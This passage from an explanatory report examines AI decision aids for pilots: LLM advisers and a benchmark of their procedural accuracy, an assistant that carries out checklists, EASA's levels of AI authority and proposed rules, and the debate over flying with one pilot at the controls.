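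The researchers started timing only when a pilot turned to the aid after the emergency began, so they did not count this preparation. Continuous support may therefore shift work to a quieter part of the flight without reducing the total. That still helps when pilots have little time to respond once an emergency begins. However, the pilots knew an emergency was coming within minutes, and they might not prepare as carefully on every long cruise.

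Thirty of the 32 pilots said that the main benefit was having the information in one place, which even the version without AI provided.

### Language models as advisers

Recent prototypes use large language models, which can handle questions their developers did not anticipate. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects OpenAI's GPT-4o to a simulated A320neo. When a warning appears or the pilot asks for help, the program sends the model the flight data, the alerts, the weather and a list of nearby airports. It also finds the ten most relevant passages in the aircraft's manuals and other documents. These passages make the model less likely to invent a procedure, but it can still apply the wrong passage.

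Three professional pilots tried the aid. In one scenario, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the model recommended continuing the approach because more systems might fail if the aircraft stayed in the air. The pilots particularly liked its comparison of diversion airports. Those who followed its advice resolved the situations sooner than those who did not, but three pilots are too few to show that the aid caused the difference, and deciding sooner helps only if the advice is right.

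*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models carry out procedures correctly. Twelve models took the role of pilot monitoring in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft, with three attempts at each of 73 emergency tasks. An attempt succeeded only if the model achieved every goal without breaking a safety rule.

The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 159 of 219 attempts, or 72.6 percent. It succeeded in all three attempts on 39 tasks. The other 42 successes were spread over the remaining 34 tasks, with no more than two on each, so it had both successes and failures on at least 21 tasks. A pilot who had seen it handle an emergency correctly in training could not assume that it would do so again.

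Across all the models, two-thirds of the failed attempts achieved the critical outcomes, such as restarting an engine, but left other steps undone. GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety rule in fewer than 3 percent of its attempts. Some wrong actions made sense as general aviation practice but contradicted the aircraft's handbook, which makes them hard for a busy pilot to catch.

The models had to work without the handbook or a checklist, but a real product would probably supply both. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how a finished aid would perform, and newer models may do better. Still, the results show why an aid should display the procedure it is following, so that the pilot can see which steps remain.

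### An assistant that acts

An aid can also carry out the steps itself. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, tested this at Cranfield University with four pilots: two from the military, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. Each was flying a simulated A330 alone, as if the other pilot had become incapacitated, when an engine's oil overheated. The assistant worked through the shutdown checklist, displaying a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds before each action, during which the pilot could stop it.

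This is what Billings called management by exception, in which the automation continues unless the pilot objects. The design was meant to reduce the pilot's workload, but pilots also had to watch the assistant. One pilot could no longer concentrate on flying because reading the checklist and working out what the computer was doing took too much attention. Another found that the steps came too quickly to check each one. Longer delays might not have helped because, as a pilot pointed out, people would then watch the countdown and neglect almost everything else.

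The handover was also awkward because the assistant left critical actions, such as cutting off the fuel, to the pilot, who had to pick up a half-finished checklist. The assistant also did not set the remaining engine to its maximum continuous thrust before the shutdown, so the aircraft began to sink below its assigned altitude. The pilots would have preferred to deal with the descent and talk to air traffic control first, because the hot engine was not urgent.

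The researchers interviewed the pilots and did not compare their performance with and without the assistant. With only four participants, the trial can reveal design problems but cannot show how common they would be or whether the assistant reduced workload overall. One pilot found a spoken commentary calming, but several worried that it would drown out the radio.

Other prototypes monitor the pilot's attention. Air-Guardian, presented by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, compares where a pilot is looking with the parts of the scene that a neural network relies on. When the two differ, the network can take a larger share of control. Saunders and colleagues describe an assistant from HAIKU, a European research project, that would direct a startled lone pilot to the most relevant instruments. Such systems could help pilots notice problems sooner, but a camera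 that tracks where pilots look can't measure what they take in.

### Whether advice buys time

An aid changes the time budget in both directions:

time gained = earlier notice + work saved − time to check the advice

A fuel leak shows how much time a decision aid could gain for a crew. On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat A330 with 306 people on board began leaking fuel over the Atlantic. About 55 minutes passed before a message alerted the crew to an imbalance between the tanks. They then fed the leaking engine from the other wing, which sent more fuel to the leak. The engines stopped 40 and 53 minutes after the message. The crew glided to a landing in the Azores, and everyone survived.

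An aid could have recognised the leak much earlier with a subtraction:

missing fuel = fuel at departure − fuel burned − fuel on board

This does not require AI, and if the aid shows its figures, a pilot can check the answer in seconds. Quick checking matters because a pilot may suspect a computer error, as the Air Transat crew did at first. Hanover was harder to check because a pilot had to think of something that was not in the table.

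An aid that responds only after an existing warning cannot give the crew earlier notice, so to be useful it has to save them more work than it adds. It has hardly any time to do that on an approach. Reading 100 words of advice takes about 25 seconds at a normal reading speed, and an aircraft at 500 feet is about 40 seconds from the runway. Advice at that point should be a word or two that the crew has practised responding to, such as "go around".

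Pilots can save the checking time by simply accepting the advice. Whether this improves decisions on average depends on how often the advice is good. If pilots always follow good advice:

share of good decisions = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *k*

Here *r* is the share of cases in which the advice is good, and *k* is the share of bad advice that pilots overcome. Suppose pilots decide well 90 percent of the time without help, and *k* is 25 percent, as it was for the eight pilots who saw only recommendations in the Hanover scenario. If the advice is good 95 percent of the time, they will decide well in about 96 percent of cases. If it is good only 80 percent of the time, they will do so in 85 percent, which is worse than having no aid. The aid breaks even when about 87 percent of its advice is good.

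Pilots can therefore rely too much on an aid and still make better decisions overall, but the average can hide a problem with rare events. An aid is most likely to be wrong in situations its developers did not foresee, and pilots who have received good advice from it for years will be least prepared to question it then.

### Europe's levels and proposed rules

The European regulator, EASA, has gone furthest in setting out rules for AI decision aids. EASA (2026) describes four levels, which differ mainly in how much authority the AI has.

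| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps the person take in information or make a decision | Makes the decisions |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 3 | Carries out operations by itself | Intervenes rarely or not at all |

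The diversion aid and LeRAAT would fall under Level 1, because the pilot makes the decision. The Cranfield assistant would probably be Level 2.

EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 in general terms, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for the first closed in March 2026, and according to Ryan, EASA had not published its responses as of September. Meanwhile, EASA has been applying its earlier guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

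The proposal would require designs that let people understand a system's limits and intervene safely. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it would initially limit how critical a function AI could perform and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. The behaviour of a pilot's decision aid would therefore change between flights only through an approved update.

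In its March 2024 concept paper on Level 1 and 2 machine learning, EASA asks designers to decide when an explanation should appear, taking account of how urgent the situation is. For example, a pilot might get one line during an emergency and the full reasoning on request once there is time. EASA also asks designers to plan for mistakes by the user and failures of the AI.

In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third version of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the person is "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the draft, describes two ways to oversee such a system. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, a separate automatic system monitors it.

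Remote oversight recreates the hardest kind of takeover, in which someone who has not been following the flight has to understand it and act after an alert. That person can do so only if the system detects its own problems early enough. EASA recognises that putting a human "in the loop" is not sufficient, and suggests that regulators ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" The 737 MAX showed how difficult that question is to answer without testing ordinary pilots who do not expect the failure.

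The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, opposes giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems with untraceable reasoning are unsuitable. This position would permit Level 1 aids but rule out much of Level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or the lower part of Level 3 before 2035.

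### One pilot at the controls

The dispute over authority is partly about jobs and costs, because an assistant that can do the work of the pilot monitoring might let airlines fly with fewer pilots. Two proposals are often confused. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during the cruise while the other is alone at the controls. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board.

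Airlines now carry three or four pilots on very long flights so that two can stay at the controls while the others sleep. With extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots might be enough. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such operations for the A350, although the airline said it had not committed to using them. Supporters argue that the cruise is quiet, that automation already does most of the flying, and that longer breaks would leave both pilots fresher for the landing. They also point out that regulators already allow one pilot to fly some business jets alone, and that airlines have removed three crew positions since the 1950s.

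Pilots' unions reply that the second pilot is a check on the first and a replacement if the first falls ill. They also cite the risk of a deliberate crash. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

A Lufthansa flight on 17 February 2024 gave both supporters and opponents of reduced crews an example. The co-pilot of an A321 flying from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and for about ten minutes nobody was in control of the aircraft, which was carrying 205 people. The autopilot kept it flying steadily, as supporters would expect, but nobody could have dealt with another problem during that time. The captain could not get in with the normal door code, and the co-pilot, still unwell, eventually opened the door from inside.

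Aviation doctors have a rule of thumb that shows how much regulators rely on the second pilot. Under the "1 percent rule", a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of flying time is critical, and that the other pilot fails to take over in one critical case in 100:

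risk of an accident per hour = 1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion

This figure matches the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure. With one pilot on board and no automatic backup, any incapacitation could destroy the aircraft, so the risk would be about a thousand times higher. To restore the old figure, an automatic system would have to detect the incapacitation and land safely in 999 cases out of 1,000. Emergency autoland suggests that the landing is achievable, but its first real use came after the pilots were wrongly judged to be incapacitated.

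When a second pilot is resting on board, the automation only has to keep the aircraft safe until that pilot returns. This is easier, but the pilot can still return too late. On Air France 447, the resting captain came back 1 minute and 37 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, when the crew probably could no longer recover reliably. A pilot who has been asleep may also need about 20 minutes to become fully alert.

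When a crew is cut from two pilots to one, the loss of backup for an incapacitated pilot is the simplest loss to measure, but the second pilot also catches mistakes. On the earlier estimate that one pilot misses 32 percent of unexpected events and a crew of two misses about 21 percent, leaving one pilot alone would increase missed events by about half. An AI assistant could make up the difference if it detected what the pilot missed, but not if it used the same faulty sensor or followed the same wrong entry.

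Randall Bailey and colleagues measured some of these effects in a NASA and FAA simulator study published in 2017. Airline pilots handled equipment failures in a two-pilot crew, in a crew with one pilot resting, or alone. Pilots working alone had a much higher workload and rated their own performance and the flight's safety lower, but pilots still overcame the failures in every arrangement. Because the researchers used the equipment of the time, their results show how much help an AI assistant would need to provide, but they didn't test whether one could provide it.

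In 2025 EASA published a study of whether flights with one pilot at the controls in cruise could be as safe as flights with two. It concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate equal safety with current cockpit designs. The main unsolved problems included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checking, and a lone pilot's need to use the toilet. Better equipment might solve some of these problems, so the study does not rule out safe flights with reduced crews.

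EASA turned instead to studying whether "smart cockpit" technology could make two-pilot flights safer. Airlines could use these flights to learn how often an assistant gives wrong advice, and how often pilots follow it, while a second pilot is still there to take over.
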